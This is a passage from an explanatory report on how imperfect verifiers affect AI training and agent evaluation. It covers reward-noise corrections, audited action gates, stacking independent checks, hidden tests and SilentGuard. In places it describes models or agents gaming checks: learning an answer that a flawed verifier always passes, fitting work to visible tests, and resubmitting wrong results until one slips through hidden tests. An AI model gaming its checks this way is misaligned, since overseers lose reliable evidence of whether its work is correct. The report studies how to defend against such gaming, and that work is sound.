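The forward correction raised the result by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the program alone. With eight attempts per problem, it helped only two of the four models. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the correction itself, because a correction for random errors mainly changes the size of the training steps, not their direction. Dropping GRPO's usual normalisation may also have had an effect.

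Both corrections assume that the verifier has one error rate for all right answers and another for all wrong ones. Cai and colleagues tested them with a verifier that breaks this assumption, rejecting 5 per cent of right answers in some formats and 45 per cent in others. Training on the uncorrected rewards lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3 to 17.6, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9.

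In that experiment, the verifier accepted the same 20 per cent of wrong answers in every format, so the model had no trick to learn. The experiment therefore did not include the most dangerous kind of systematic error. In the earlier example of a rare wrong answer that always passes, training would still favour that answer under either correction. The backward correction would give it a reward of 1.12, compared with an average of 1 for right answers, and the forward correction would give it a weight of 0.1, compared with an average of 0. A formula that uses only the verdict can't separate two answers that receive the same verdict. When superficial features of an answer predict its verdict, Cai and colleagues recommend improving the verifier as well as applying a correction.

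### Can the added checks be trusted?

Every remedy so far is another verifier, and it can be wrong too. In the training experiment, rewarding the answers that the second model rescued lowered the final score of three models out of four. When Reddy and colleagues compared the requests that their gates had blocked with the correct solutions, they found large differences:

| Gate | Requests blocked | Rightly blocked | Wrongly blocked |
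|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses cancellations that the policy forbids | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Refuses changes to a record that the agent has not read | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Refuses baggage changes that break the allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Refuses changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The cancellation gate accounted for nearly all the improvement in the agent's success rate. Only the audit revealed that the baggage gate blocked good requests in 40 of 42 cases.

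An imperfect check is still worth adding if it prevents more harm than it causes, so the objection is not decisive. When the agent cannot recover from a block, the harm prevented by correct blocks must exceed the value lost to incorrect ones. The baggage gate would meet this condition only if a wrong change did more than 20 times as much harm as a right one did good. On the new types of fault, SilentGuard stopped 79 wrong counts and 43 right ones, so it was worthwhile there if a wrong count did at least about half as much harm as a right one did good. Developers can therefore stop adding checks when the next one would cause more harm than it prevents.

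Requiring a result to pass two checks reduces false passes most when the checks make different mistakes. Suppose the first check accepts 20 per cent of wrong results and the second accepts 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, only 2 per cent of wrong results pass both. If the first check accepts every wrong result that the second accepts, 10 per cent pass both. Suppose also that the agent is right 30 per cent of the time and that each check independently accepts 90 per cent of right results. With only the first check, 34 per cent of passing results are wrong. Requiring both checks lowers that share to 5 per cent if their errors on wrong results are independent, but only to 22 per cent if the first check accepts every wrong result that the second does.

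The extra check also rejects some correct results, reducing the share that pass from 90 to 81 per cent. A third check of the same kind would reduce it to 73 per cent.

Developers can measure how often two checks accept the same wrong results by running the second check on wrong results that the first has accepted. Two checks are less likely to make the same mistakes if they use different evidence, for example if one runs a test suite and the other reads the database. Several language models judging the same text may share most of their errors, and so may several versions of one simulator.

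### Limits on what the agent can see and do

A team can keep some tests hidden from the agent and run them only on work that has passed the visible ones. A large gap between the two pass rates suggests that the agent fitted its work to the visible tests, whether deliberately or not. Teams also need to limit attempts at the hidden tests, because each new attempt gives a wrong result another chance to pass. If 20 per cent of an agent's wrong results pass the hidden tests, an agent that submits five different wrong results has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

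The agent also needs an acceptable way to stop without a result, such as handing the task to a person or answering that a count cannot be determined. Dip and colleagues estimated how a check called SilentGuard would change agents' answers if a quarter of all tool calls were faulty. Out of 100 questions, agents without a check gave about 68 right answers and 22 wrong ones and left 10 unanswered, while agents with SilentGuard gave about 65 right answers and 2 wrong ones and left 33 unanswered. If leaving a question unanswered does neither good nor harm, SilentGuard is the better choice as long as a wrong answer does more than about 15 per cent as much harm as a right answer does good.
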